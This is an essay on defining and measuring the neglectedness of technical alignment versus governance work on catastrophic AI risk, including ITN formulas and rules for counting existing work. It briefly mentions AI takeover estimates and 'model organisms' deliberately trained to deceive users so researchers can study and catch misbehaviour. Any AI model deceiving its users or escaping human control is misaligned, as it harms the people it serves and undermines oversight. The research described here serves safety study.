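# Defining and measuring neglectedness for work on catastrophic AI risk

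## Why neglectedness is used to choose between alignment and governance

Charity researchers call a problem neglected when few people work on it and little money goes to it. The first resources to reach a problem usually do more good than later ones, so a newcomer can often achieve more in a neglected field than in a crowded one. Donors and career advisers have applied this reasoning to malaria, lead poisoning and factory farming, and they also apply it to the dangers of advanced AI. It has been difficult to apply there because technical alignment and governance compete for the same newcomers, and each has informed supporters who think it is badly neglected.

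### Catastrophic AI risk and the work against it

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. This excludes many harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Estimates of the risk vary widely. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries no harder to prevent one than it does today, a figure discussed in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) by the head of the French think tank CeSIA.

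Technical alignment work is research that aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, or to find out whether they do. Some researchers work on mechanistic interpretability, which means trying to work out which computations inside a trained neural network produce its answers, since nobody designed its inner workings by hand. Others train a model to misbehave on purpose, for example by deceiving its user, to study how misbehaviour arises and test ways of catching it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. The field is much wider than these two examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists research areas ranging from defining a system's purpose to verifying that the finished system serves it, including ways to assess the risk of losing control.

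Governance work is research, advocacy, lawmaking and enforcement that aims to shape how companies and governments build and use AI. Advocacy tries to persuade the public or decision-makers. For example, Samuel Buteau, working alone in Canada for the campaign group ControlAI, formed a cross-party group of members of parliament who publicly signed the campaign's statement. Parliament then held a series of hearings on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people in every area. Other governance work is closer to enforcement and looks more like engineering. CeSIA's staff, for example, work with the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, to develop tests for harmful manipulation by AI models, for use under the EU's AI Act.

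### What one more person adds

Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of resources, as opposed to the average good done by all units so far. For example, the first doctor to settle in a village sets broken bones, treats pneumonia and saves mothers who would otherwise die in childbirth. A tenth doctor mostly shortens the wait for people with sore throats, because the other nine already do the more urgent work. Someone deciding whether to become the tenth doctor should consider what would change if they came, rather than the average value of the village's doctors, which still looks high because it includes the first doctor's patients.

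*How many lives does a doctor save?*, written by a former junior doctor for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates the difference between a doctor's average and marginal impact in Britain. Dividing the total benefit of medicine by the number of doctors gives an average of about 70 lives saved per career. Across countries, however, ill health falls steeply as the number of doctors rises from zero to about 50 per 100,000 people, then barely falls further. Britain has about 300 per 100,000. On this curve, an additional British doctor prevents the loss of about 5 years of healthy life each year, or 200 over a 40-year career, equivalent to saving about seven lives.

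Even seven is probably too high. Countries with more doctors are also richer, and wealth improves health in many other ways. When the author adjusted for wealth, education and similar factors, the estimate fell by about half and the remaining link was no longer statistically significant. Further corrections reduced the estimate to one or two lives per career. These figures are rough because they come from comparing countries, so their exact values deserve little weight. The mechanism is easier to believe than the figures. When the author left the health service, the remaining doctors took over the most important cases and dropped the least important tasks, so patients lost much less than the author's workload would suggest.

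Economists call this pattern diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* compares it to picking fruit, where people take the low-hanging fruit first and then have to climb more for each further meal. 80,000 Hours expects diminishing returns in most broad fields, but allows for exceptions in fields with fewer than about 100 people, where each new person may make the others more useful.

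### The three factors and where they came from

Neglectedness is one of three parts of the ITN framework, which compares problems by importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far extra resources help) and neglectedness (how few resources the problem has). *Strategic Cause Selection*, published by the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses lead poisoning as an example of all three. Lead kills more than 1.5 million people a year, so the problem is important. It is also tractable. After researchers found high levels of lead in Bangladeshi turmeric in 2019 and the local authorities acted, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%. The problem was also neglected, since before 2024 philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on it, while malaria, tuberculosis and other diseases with a similar burden received about a hundred times more.

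Few problems are at once large, neglected and tractable. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Only a handful of institutes study how to prevent its causes, but many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about, so it may be a poor choice for a career despite its scale and neglectedness.

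In the framework, neglectedness is a matter of degree, whereas in everyday speech a neglected problem is one that nobody works on. A problem with thousands of people working on it may be neglected compared with one that has millions. Some writers stretch the term further. The blog post *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability* defines neglectedness as the good that an additional person would do, which builds the conclusion into the definition. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, follows the more common usage, in which neglectedness concerns the resources that people currently devote to a problem. This definition makes neglectedness measurable. How much good an extra person would do is then a separate question, and the answer also depends on the problem's importance and tractability.

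The framework began as a grantmaker's checklist. In Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donors seem least thoughtful at the first step, picking a cause, and that this step probably accounts for most of the difference between good and mediocre philanthropy. GiveWell Labs, the research project that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving, set out to choose causes more systematically. *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, May 2013) listed three questions to ask of every cause: what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it. Karnofsky was looking for causes with little philanthropic money and presence relative to their importance and tractability. The first look at a cause took about 20 hours.

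A year later the three questions had become named criteria, which Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* called importance, tractability and crowdedness (the opposite of neglectedness). He also noticed a problem that remains today. Crowdedness can mean that an area gets a lot of attention, a lot of money from interest groups, or a lot of money from philanthropists, and an area can be crowded in one sense but not in another. For example, a policy area may have plenty of academic research and hardly any think-tank work.

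Owen Cotton-Barratt, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derived the mathematical version in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) while trying to estimate the value of research on a problem when nobody knows how hard it is. The three terms in his formula matched the three factors that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours were already using informally. "We did not set out to reproduce the three-factor model," Cotton-Barratt wrote, and he took the match as some evidence that the informal model was sound. 80,000 Hours adopted a quantitative version that Cotton-Barratt had developed in late 2014, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, and renamed importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

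### Choosing between two answers to one danger

The framework appeals to people choosing a career because it turns a vague question into a rough calculation. 80,000 Hours says that if two problems are similar in scale and one receives ten times the resources of the other, progress on the first will be roughly ten times harder. Few other considerations make that much difference. Personal fit may be one of them, since the charity also says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. Someone who is gifted at mathematics and hates meetings should probably not move into lobbying just because the field is small.

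Grantmakers make the same calculation with larger amounts. In 2024 Coefficient Giving launched a fund for work on lead exposure, which gave out $42 million in its first year and more than tripled the previous rate of philanthropic spending on the problem. The same $42 million would have raised the more than $80 billion the world spends on cancer research each year by about 0.05%. But Coefficient Giving says it will also fund work in crowded areas that are important enough, and over the past decade it has come to give importance more weight than the other two factors.

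Alignment and governance work aim to prevent the same catastrophe, so, unlike in most comparisons of causes, importance is the same on both sides and only tractability and neglectedness can differ. Tractability is usually the hardest factor to score, as 80,000 Hours notes, because it means predicting the future instead of measuring something that exists. Nobody has a good way to find out in advance how much safer another hundred interpretability researchers would make the world, or another hundred lobbyists. Neglectedness looks like a matter of counting, so people give it more weight than one factor out of three should have. But counting the people in each field would not show whether governance could remove far more of the danger than alignment could, or the reverse, because that difference is part of tractability.

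Some people reject the premise that a small field is promising. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability* contrasts effective altruists with the political left, who see a movement's size as a reason to join it because they think only large numbers of people can shift power. This objection applies more strongly to lobbying and campaigning than to laboratory research.

### One framework, two answers

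People who accept the premise still give different answers. A much-discussed 2023 post was titled *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people at most tasks. Nguyen and Barnett's *PSA* (2026) similarly said that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. Its list consisted of the Alignment Research Center, probably one newly announced organisation, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. It left out most of what the rest of the AI safety community does, including evaluations of model capabilities and much of the work on making current models behave well. One commenter thought this far too narrow and estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, which the commenter said was still "fewer than you might think".

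In a post the same summer, the head of CeSIA also found very few people working in governance. By the post's count, AI safety governance has about 500 people in roughly 45 organisations, and only about a fifth of those people spend their time persuading decision-makers rather than doing research. By contrast, the United Nations climate convention has admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers. The author concedes that the comparison is loose, and has an interest, since CeSIA does the kind of work the author wants more of. But Michael Dickens, in a 2025 review for donors cited in the post, similarly concluded that advocacy is far more neglected than research.

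These claims can all be true at once because they rest on different counts. Nguyen and Barnett count only the people who work directly on superintelligence. The head of CeSIA counts everyone in governance, then only the advocates, and then compares the result with the climate movement. Comparing a broad count of one field with a narrow count of the other can produce almost any ranking. 80,000 Hours warns in its guide to the framework that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently.

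Either alignment or governance can come out as the more neglected field, depending on five choices: which existing work to count in each field, which resource to measure (people, money or political attention), whether to measure effort per year or the total so far, whether to include money that donors have pledged but not yet spent, and what to compare the totals with.

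## The formula, and what it requires of a measurement

The good that one extra person or dollar would do against AI risk is hard to estimate directly. 80,000 Hours therefore splits it into three ratios, in the hope that each will be easier to estimate alone:

- Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

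Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra person or dollar, because "% of the problem solved" cancels between importance and tractability, and "% increase in resources" cancels between tractability and neglectedness.

Suppose that solving 1% of a problem saves 500 lives, that 1% more resources solves another 0.2% of the problem, and that the world spends $10 million on it. An extra $10,000 is then 0.1% more resources, which solves 0.02% of the problem and saves 10 lives. If the world spent $100 million and the other two numbers stayed the same, the same $10,000 would save one life.

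80,000 Hours estimates tractability by asking what share of the remaining problem people would solve by doubling the direct effort on it. It introduced this question to replace a qualitative score. 80,000 Hours expects a doubling to reduce the damage by 10–100% where progress is easy and by perhaps 1% where progress is slow.

### Where 1/R comes from

Let R be the resources already at work on a problem. If R is 1,000 dollars, one more dollar increases it by one part in 1,000, or in general by 1/R. Formal neglectedness therefore equals 1/R by definition, as the EA Forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out. If every dollar were equally useful, 1/R would still fall as R grew, but tractability would rise in proportion to R, so the next dollar would be just as useful as before.

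So a smaller R means a more valuable next dollar only if tractability does not rise along with R. Under logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources brings the same amount of progress, tractability stays constant. In symbols:

progress = k × ln(R) + a constant

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and k is larger for more tractable problems. The value of the next unit is the slope of this curve:

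value of the next unit = k/R

A 1% rise in resources consists of R/100 units, each worth about k/R, so it produces about k/100 of progress however large the field is. A doubling always produces about 0.69k. The value of an extra unit falls only through the factor 1/R, which is why neglectedness can be a separate factor. Multiplying k/R by the importance of the problem gives the good done per extra unit.

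Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns starts from a field with many problems whose difficulty varies enormously and has little to do with how useful their solutions are. If ten problems cost about $1,000 each to solve, ten cost $10,000 and ten cost $100,000, then the three batches cost about $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million. If the average solution is equally useful in every batch, each batch brings the same benefit at ten times the cost of the one before, so total benefit grows logarithmically with spending. The argument fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others.

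The evidence for the pattern is suggestive. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this result. Spending on drug development has also grown exponentially, but the number of drugs approved each year in the United States has not, though Cotton-Barratt notes that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only cause. Neither example involves lobbying or regulation. Cotton-Barratt expects the pattern to hold for lobbying on a range of related policies, but offers no data.

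Cotton-Barratt also argues for taking neglectedness more seriously than tractability. If a problem is soluble but nobody knows how hard it is, his model puts tractability at roughly p/ln(m), where p is the chance of success by the time people have spent m times as much as they have so far. His example is nuclear fusion, with $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time people have spent 100 times as much as they have today. The expected benefit of each extra dollar is then about $22. If the same even chance took 10,000 times as much spending, the benefit per dollar would only halve, to about $11, whereas a hundredfold increase in annual spending would divide the original $22 by a hundred. The model does not cover problems that may be impossible, such as perpetual motion, or ones that are certain to take very long, such as sending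 people to other stars.

This is a good reason to look at neglectedness when fields differ in size by factors of 100 or 1,000. It is a weaker reason when the choice is between alignment and governance. By the broader counts mentioned earlier, a few hundred people work directly on alignment and about 500 on governance. A threefold difference in tractability, which the model easily allows, would outweigh that gap.

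### How far the answer depends on the curve

If two problems have the same importance and the same k, but R is 100 for one and 1,000 for the other, the next unit is worth k/100 in the first and k/1,000 in the second. It therefore does ten times as much good in the smaller field. For the next unit to do equal good in both, the larger field would need a k ten times as large.

The factor of ten comes from the logarithmic curve, and other curves give different factors. In this table, both problems always lie on the same curve.

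| How returns fall | Progress from R units grows like | Value of the next unit is proportional to | Advantage of the smaller field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | R | 1 | 1× |
| Slowly | √R | 1/√R | 3.2× |
| Logarithmically | ln(R) | 1/R | 10× |
| Fast | a ceiling minus 1/√R | 1/R^1.5 | 32× |
| Very fast | a ceiling minus 1/R | 1/R² | 100× |

For the same two counts, the smaller field's advantage can therefore be anywhere from nothing to a hundredfold, depending on the curve. If progress grew faster than R, the larger field would be the better choice. The curve matters less when the fields are closer in size. If one field has twice as many people as the other, the smaller field's advantage is 1.4 times under square-root returns, 2 times under logarithmic returns and 4 times in the last row.

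Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields and followed a square root in young ones. Counting first-rate contributors is a doubtful way to measure progress, as Cotton-Barratt says. But alignment and AI governance are both young, and if they follow the square-root pattern, a tenfold difference in size gives only about a threefold difference in value.

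Cotton-Barratt's simulations also produced slightly flatter curves than the logarithm. He modelled 100 equally useful problems, each 5% harder than the last, with researchers working on all of them at once because they could not tell which were easy. When resources doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of the next unit fell by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the difference from logarithmic returns is an artefact, because his simulated field runs out of problems while real fields usually keep finding new ones.

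So the logarithm is a reasonable default when nobody knows more about the field. It would be a mistake to report "ten times as neglected" as though it meant "ten times as valuable".

### Three uses of the word

People use "neglectedness" for the formal factor 1/R, for an input to tractability, and for an informal filter. Each use needs a different kind of count.

As a factor in the formula, neglectedness has to be a number and use the same definition of the problem as the other two factors. 80,000 Hours turns it into a score that rises by two points for every tenfold drop in resources. A problem with $100 million of direct spending a year scores 6, and one with $10 million scores 8. Because the scores are logarithmic, people can add them instead of multiplying the factors.

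Tractability can also be defined as the share of the problem solved per extra dollar, rather than per percentage increase in resources. The EA Forum post *Against neglectedness* prefers a definition of this kind. Tractability then depends on the amount already spent, as well as on factors such as how strongly people oppose a solution and how many parties have to cooperate on it. R gives the problem's position on the curve, and the other evidence helps to establish the curve's shape. Multiplying this version of tractability by 1/R would count crowding twice. For example, if k is 100 and R is 1,000, the next unit is worth 0.1. Multiplying by 1/R again would give 0.0001.

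People can use neglectedness as an informal filter to decide which causes on a long list deserve a closer look. A rough count is good enough for this. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on addressing factory farming. Either figure could be wrong by a factor of three, and factory farming would still look far more neglected. A commenter on another forum post, *A cause can be too neglected*, thinks the informal framework is best for ruling causes out and the formal one is best for comparing scores.

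The filter doesn't help much in choosing between alignment and governance, because both have already passed it. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when the total scores differ by at least 4 points, a hundredfold difference, and treats a gap of 3 or less as a close call. If 300 people worked on alignment and 500 on governance, the two fields' neglectedness scores would differ by less than half a point.

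### Objections to the factor

*Against neglectedness* objects that the formula is just a longer way of writing "good done per extra dollar". The terms in between cancel, so their values don't affect the result, and one could multiply and divide by any unrelated quantity instead. The algebra is right, but terms that cancel can still be useful when they are easier to estimate than the result. A surveyor who cannot climb a cliff can find its height by measuring the distance to its foot and multiplying by the ratio of height to distance, even though the distance cancels. Similarly, someone with no idea what another $1,000 would do for alignment may still have a rough idea of what doubling the field would do, and can find out how large the field is.

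The objection has more force when someone can assess the next unit directly. A donor deciding whether to pay for a campaigner in another parliament can look at what Samuel Buteau achieved in Canada, and that should count for more than the number of AI lobbyists in the world. The donor should still ask whether someone else would pay for the campaigner anyway. Nobody has this kind of direct evidence for whole fields, so the count remains useful for them.

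*Against neglectedness* also criticises how people use the factor. 80,000 Hours' profile of climate change listed the roughly $8 billion a year that the US government spent on the problem as an argument against working on it. The post objects that an entrepreneur would hardly avoid an industry because it was attracting a lot of money. In the comments, someone from 80,000 Hours replied that the charity's overall judgement already put AI safety and climate change closer together than a naive use of the formula would. Readers who see only the formula may not make that adjustment.

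### Trouble at both ends of a field

As R approaches zero, 1/R grows without limit, and it is undefined for a problem that nobody works on. The formula would make the first dollar spent on an untouched problem infinitely effective. *A cause can be too neglected* describes what happens instead, using problems such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. The first people to work on such a problem have to build the knowledge from scratch. They usually need to start an organisation in which every employee is a beginner, and then persuade donors to care about something the donors have never heard of.

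Suppose that the first 10 units all go to such start-up costs. The third unit then achieves nothing by itself, but the formula values it at k/2. One commenter on the post replied that tractability should account for this, because a small increase in resources solves very little of a new problem. The formula then still holds, but tractability is no longer constant. Another commenter suggested measuring the effect of an investment of a given size instead of one extra dollar, since a large grant may cover a project's start-up costs and a small one will not. The post's author adds that exploring a new cause can be worthwhile for what people learn about it.

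80,000 Hours avoids this difficulty by assuming that every problem already receives at least $1 million, unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Alignment and governance as wholes each employ hundreds of people, so R is not close to zero for either. The difficulty returns when someone defines a field so narrowly that almost nobody works in it, as Nguyen and Barnett did with direct work on aligning superintelligence. The value of 1/R is then very large, but it is also least reliable when R is this small.

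A related worry concerns problems whose solutions have no value until they are complete. *Against neglectedness* suggests that making advanced AI safe may be like this, because a system that is almost right might still be catastrophic. If a solution takes a fixed amount of work, the first hour contributes as much as the last, so returns do not diminish. The best answer is Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem of unknown difficulty. Nobody knows whether alignment needs another thousand person-years or another million. If the total work required is about as likely to lie in one order of magnitude as in the next, each doubling of total effort adds the same chance of success. Returns are then logarithmic in expectation, even though success would come all at once.

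Politics has thresholds too. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* observes that a bill needs a majority, so the vote that completes the majority is worth a lot and the votes before and after it may be worth nothing. One commenter replied that research on lobbying and campaign finance suggests diminishing returns. The author was not convinced. The lobbying study had found that lobbying works better on issues that get little public attention, which does not show that each further dollar spent on one issue buys less. Uncertainty strengthens the case for diminishing returns here, as it does in research, because a campaigner rarely knows how many votes are missing. But the case is still weaker for governance than for research, and anyone who applies the same 1/R to both assumes that the difference does not matter.

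### When other funders know something

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes an objection that applies even if returns diminish as expected. Suppose all other donors share your values, know the facts and give where the next dollar does the most good. They will move money from causes with lower returns to causes with higher ones until the next dollar does equal good in every cause they fund. The amount of funding a cause receives then doesn't predict the value of adding to it. Causes with no funding at all will tend to be the worst, because informed donors have considered and rejected them.

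Real donors fall well short of this, but even a partial effect can matter. Suppose the problems with R = 100 and R = 1,000 look equally tractable from outside. If the second attracted more money because its funders correctly judged it to be three times as tractable, the smaller field's advantage falls from a factor of 10 to about 3.3. If they correctly judged it to be ten times as tractable, the advantage disappears. According to the post, the extreme case may come close to describing choices between causes that effective altruists already rate highly. Alignment and governance fit that description, so the objection is more serious for them than for factory farming and global health.

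A partial remedy is to ask why a field is small. 80,000 Hours regards neglect as a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for it, such as a society placing too little value on future generations. That undervaluation may explain why few people work on catastrophic AI risk, but not why one response to that risk is smaller than another, because both protect the same future people. The difference would need another explanation, such as that companies can sell a better-behaved model but not a regulation.

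### What belongs in R

Most of these objections limit how much a count can show. The formula also limits what can go into the count. The next unit is worth less in a large field because earlier resources have already taken the best opportunities. This gives a test for any measurement of neglectedness:

**R must hold the resources whose presence lowers the value of the next unit, because they do work that the next unit would otherwise do, and it must hold them in units that one can add.**

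Under the first half of the test, a resource belongs in R if its disappearance would leave useful work for the newcomer. Motives and job titles do not matter, so commercial work on making models behave well can count if a safety researcher would otherwise have had to do it.

80,000 Hours follows this rule even though it usually counts only direct effort, meaning the work of groups that are consciously trying to solve the problem. For ageing, this leaves out general biomedical research, which is probably responsible for most of the progress. 80,000 Hours corrects for the omission in tractability. Suppose a problem has 100 units of direct effort and 900 equally useful units of indirect effort. Counting everything gives R = 1,000, and the next unit is worth k/1,000. Counting only direct effort gives R = 100, but a 1% increase in direct effort is only a 0.1% increase in total effort, so tractability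 is a tenth of what it was and the next unit is still worth k/1,000.

The two methods agree only if people use one of them consistently. Someone who combines the narrow count of 100 with the tractability from the broad count will get k/100, which is ten times too high. The same error occurs when someone quotes neglectedness by itself, as people often do in arguments about alignment and governance. There is then no tractability estimate to correct for what the count omits, so R has to include all effort that does the work a newcomer would do, with less weight for less useful effort.

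Opponents should not be counted as resources. In a footnote, *Against neglectedness* points out that some climate campaigners promote nuclear power while others fight it. Counting both groups as resources would make climate change look less neglected, even if they cancelled each other out completely. Counting lobbyists who oppose a safety bill along with those who support it would make AI governance look less neglected in the same way. An opponent may well lower the value of the next supporter by making the bill harder to pass, but this should enter the formula as lower tractability. The test includes the clause about work because opponents do none of the supporter's work.

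Some resources raise the value of the next unit. A team that finds out which problems are worth solving, or builds a tool that every later researcher can use, may create more opportunities than it uses up. *Against neglectedness* gives this as one reason returns in a field might increase for a while. Counting such a team only as crowding will make the field look less promising than it is.

The second half of the test concerns units. The 80,000 Hours table gives a score of 6 to both a problem with $100 million a year and one with 1,000 full-time staff, which implies an exchange rate of $100,000 a year per person. Adding the dollars to the people would count much of the effort twice, because a large part of the money pays the staff. 80,000 Hours instead uses whichever measure gives the lower score, reasoning that most of the resources must be there. By this rule, a problem with $1 billion a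 year and 1,000 staff scores 4 instead of 6. A headcount is also a poor guide to how much work people have already done if a few exceptional people make most of the progress, as *Against neglectedness* says they do.

In the comments on *Against neglectedness*, the person from 80,000 Hours proposed a way to combine money and people without adding them:

effective resources = √(funding × talent)

Quadrupling either the money or the number of people doubles effective resources. The formula is attractive because it allows new money to make an extra person more useful, for instance when a field has grants to give and nobody to take them. But if returns are logarithmic, progress is half of k times the logarithm of funding, plus half of k times the logarithm of talent. The value of an extra person then depends only on how many people there are, and the value of an extra dollar only on how many dollars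 there are.

In that case a jobseeker should compare fields by how many people work in them, and a donor should compare them by how much funding they receive. Suppose one field has 1,000 people and $100 million a year, and another has 500 people and $200 million a year. If the fields are otherwise alike, the next person is worth twice as much in the second field, but the next dollar is worth twice as much in the first.

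## Which existing work counts

The reference pool is the set of resources that someone counts as already at work on a problem. A few hundred people say openly that they work on AI to prevent a catastrophe, and any sensible pool includes them. Many thousands of other engineers, academics and officials make AI safer, or try to, for different reasons. The decision to include or exclude this larger group can affect an estimate of neglectedness more than the accuracy of the count does.

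There are three plausible rules for entry:

- Purpose: work counts if people do it in order to reduce catastrophic AI risk.
- Effect: work counts if it does reduce that risk, whatever the motive.
- Substitution: work counts if the next person to join would otherwise do it.

The rules can classify the same ordinary work differently. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post arguing that most counts of the field are too low, was installing AI models in hospital radiology clinics. The models were unreliable on unfamiliar images, so the team built more models to spot outliers and check that each scan showed the right body part. The team didn't do this to prevent human extinction, so the work fails the purpose rule. It passes the effect rule if it taught anyone how to make advanced AI more reliable, and the substitution rule only if a safety researcher would otherwise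 have had to build the same kind of detector.

### The case for and against each rule

Most published counts decide which work to include by its purpose. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* covers research on existential and similar risks from advanced AI, and leaves out fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. In 2018 Seb Farquhar put the field's total at $9.09 million, excluding people who worked on auditing or transparency "for other reasons", as *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* notes. 80,000 Hours says it focuses on direct effort because indirect effort is hard to measure and its usefulness is even harder to judge.

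Researchers' aims may also predict how useful their work is to AI safety. One commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* thought that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with its core problems. The commenter guessed that researchers in and around effective altruism had done about 70% of the valuable work, even though academia is far larger.

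Motives are hard to see from outside, so people who try to count work by its purpose often end up counting what is labelled AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations that work on AI safety and estimates the staff of each. A university researcher objected in the comments that this misses people who work on little else but don't call it AI safety, and the author agreed that the count was only a proxy. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* makes the same criticism and estimates that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks, though not all of them work on power-seeking AI. Counting by label can also include work that fails the purpose rule. The 2025 count includes 20 people at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* had described as working on many relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment.

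That post uses the Stanford centre to argue that effect should decide which work counts, because a catastrophe prevented by accident is still prevented. Its other examples include inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what someone wants from how they behave, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it.

But a rule that counts work by its effects has no obvious limit. Another commenter pointed out that it would be odd to call animal welfare crowded because a huge academic field studies animals. People may also disagree about whether the work helps or harms. *When is AI safety research harmful* imagines household robots that would injure babies without some basic safety research. The research makes the robots profitable, and companies may then deploy more powerful systems that seem safe at first but turn out to be dangerous.

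An effect rule can also include work that doesn't reduce what remains for others to do. An engineer who improves security at a power station may make an AI catastrophe slightly less likely, but the next alignment researcher still has as many problems to solve, and the same laws still need to be written. The engineer's work reduces the amount at stake, so it belongs under importance.

Substitution fits the formula best because R must meet the same test. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) argues that the number of people or dollars matters only as a proxy for whether the most promising interventions are still available.

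Its main drawback is that the answer depends on who the next person is. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* expects "academic-style" safety research to become less neglected as universities take it up. That should matter to someone considering a PhD in the subject, and much less to someone who wants to do research that universities would never fund. Funders face the same issue. Coefficient Giving looks for causes that get less attention from donors, businesses and governments. When it was called Open Philanthropy, its wording was "particularly other major philanthropists". The older wording makes sense if only another philanthropist would make the same grant. If a company would pay for the project anyway, the company's money should be counted too.

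Judging substitution also requires guessing what would have happened otherwise, and existing work sometimes makes a newcomer more useful. *tlevin's quick takes* suggests looking at a busy area and asking whether one could be a "force multiplier" for the projects already there. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argued that two methods of supervising AI can replace each other, so neglecting one does little harm. But alignment and robustness (keeping a system reliable in unfamiliar conditions) probably both have to succeed, according to the commenter, so progress on robustness can make alignment work more valuable.

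Substitution is still the right rule in principle, since the other rules can give wrong answers even with perfect information. Judging work by its purpose is a tolerable shortcut when few outsiders do similar work, but a poor one for AI because many outsiders do.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the rules to six kinds of existing work. "In" means that the work belongs in the reference pool.

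| Existing work | Purpose | Effect | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company team trains chatbots to refuse harmful requests | Mostly out | Partly in | Depends on the newcomer |
| A developer's researchers work on interpretability | In, if safety is the motive | Probably in | Mostly in |
| A government institute tests models for dangerous abilities | In | In | Mostly in |
| An official enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Partly in | Partly in | Depends on the newcomer |
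| A group works on algorithmic bias | Out | Partly in | Mostly out |
| A government restricts chip exports | Mostly out | Disputed | Mostly out |

Companies have commercial reasons to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. The radiology commenter expected Google and Microsoft to put a lot of effort into aligning language models because nobody could sell one that produced racist text. 80,000 Hours lists several of the same methods as technical safety work, including training on human ratings of a model's answers, but warns that they may fail once people can no longer judge what a model produces. Work on refusals is well staffed, while most of the work on supervising systems smarter than people is still undone. The refusal team should therefore count almost fully for a newcomer who wants to improve refusals, but very little for one who wants to supervise those systems.

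Interpretability researchers at a developer are closer substitutes for newcomers to alignment, because they are trying to answer many of the same questions as someone who joins a university group to study a model's inner workings. But not all research described as explaining models should count. The radiology commenter estimated that more than 90% of explainability research at the time had very little value for understanding how models work, since most of it aimed to increase users' trust. Research of that kind leaves nearly all the interpretability work still to be done.

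All three rules give the same result for a government institute that tests models for catastrophic risks, at least if an independent evaluator could run the same tests. Which field the testers belong to is less clear. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 50 people from the UK AI Security Institute as technical and another 25 as non-technical.

The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models cover copyright as well as severe risks, so an official who enforces them may spend only part of the week on catastrophic risk. Someone who hoped to do that part of the job will find that the official is already doing it. The official isn't doing the work of a campaigner for an international treaty, and may even help the campaigner, because a well-enforced law is a better model for other countries.

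Published sources disagree about whether work on algorithmic bias counts. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* excludes fairness, while *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* lists parts of it among the research areas relevant to alignment. Under the substitution rule, a group that checks hiring software for racial bias barely counts towards alignment, because it does almost none of an alignment researcher's work. If the group also campaigns for compulsory audits of all powerful AI models, it does some of the work that a newcomer to governance would do, so it counts partly towards that field.

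Export controls are even harder to classify. 80,000 Hours includes regulating access to computing resources among the policies that could make a loss of control less likely. But governments usually restrict chip exports for military and economic reasons, and the effect on catastrophic risk is uncertain. The controls could slow dangerous development in the target country, or push that country to build its own chips. It makes more sense to count the people doing particular tasks than to count the whole policy, because an analyst working out how to track chips after their sale might do a lot of what a treaty negotiator would otherwise do, while a customs officer looking for smuggled chips does none of it.

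### Counting work in part

These cases suggest counting some resources in part:

R = Σ w·r

Here r is the size of each existing resource, and w is the share of it that displaces catastrophic-risk work a newcomer would otherwise do. A resource counts in full when w = 1 and not at all when w = 0. The symbol Σ means adding up the results.

Suppose 500 people work full time on a field and 5,000 others do adjacent work. The 500 all have w = 1. If returns are logarithmic, the choice of w for the other 5,000 has these effects:

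| w for the adjacent workforce | R | Value of the next person, compared with w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 5,500 | 1/11 |

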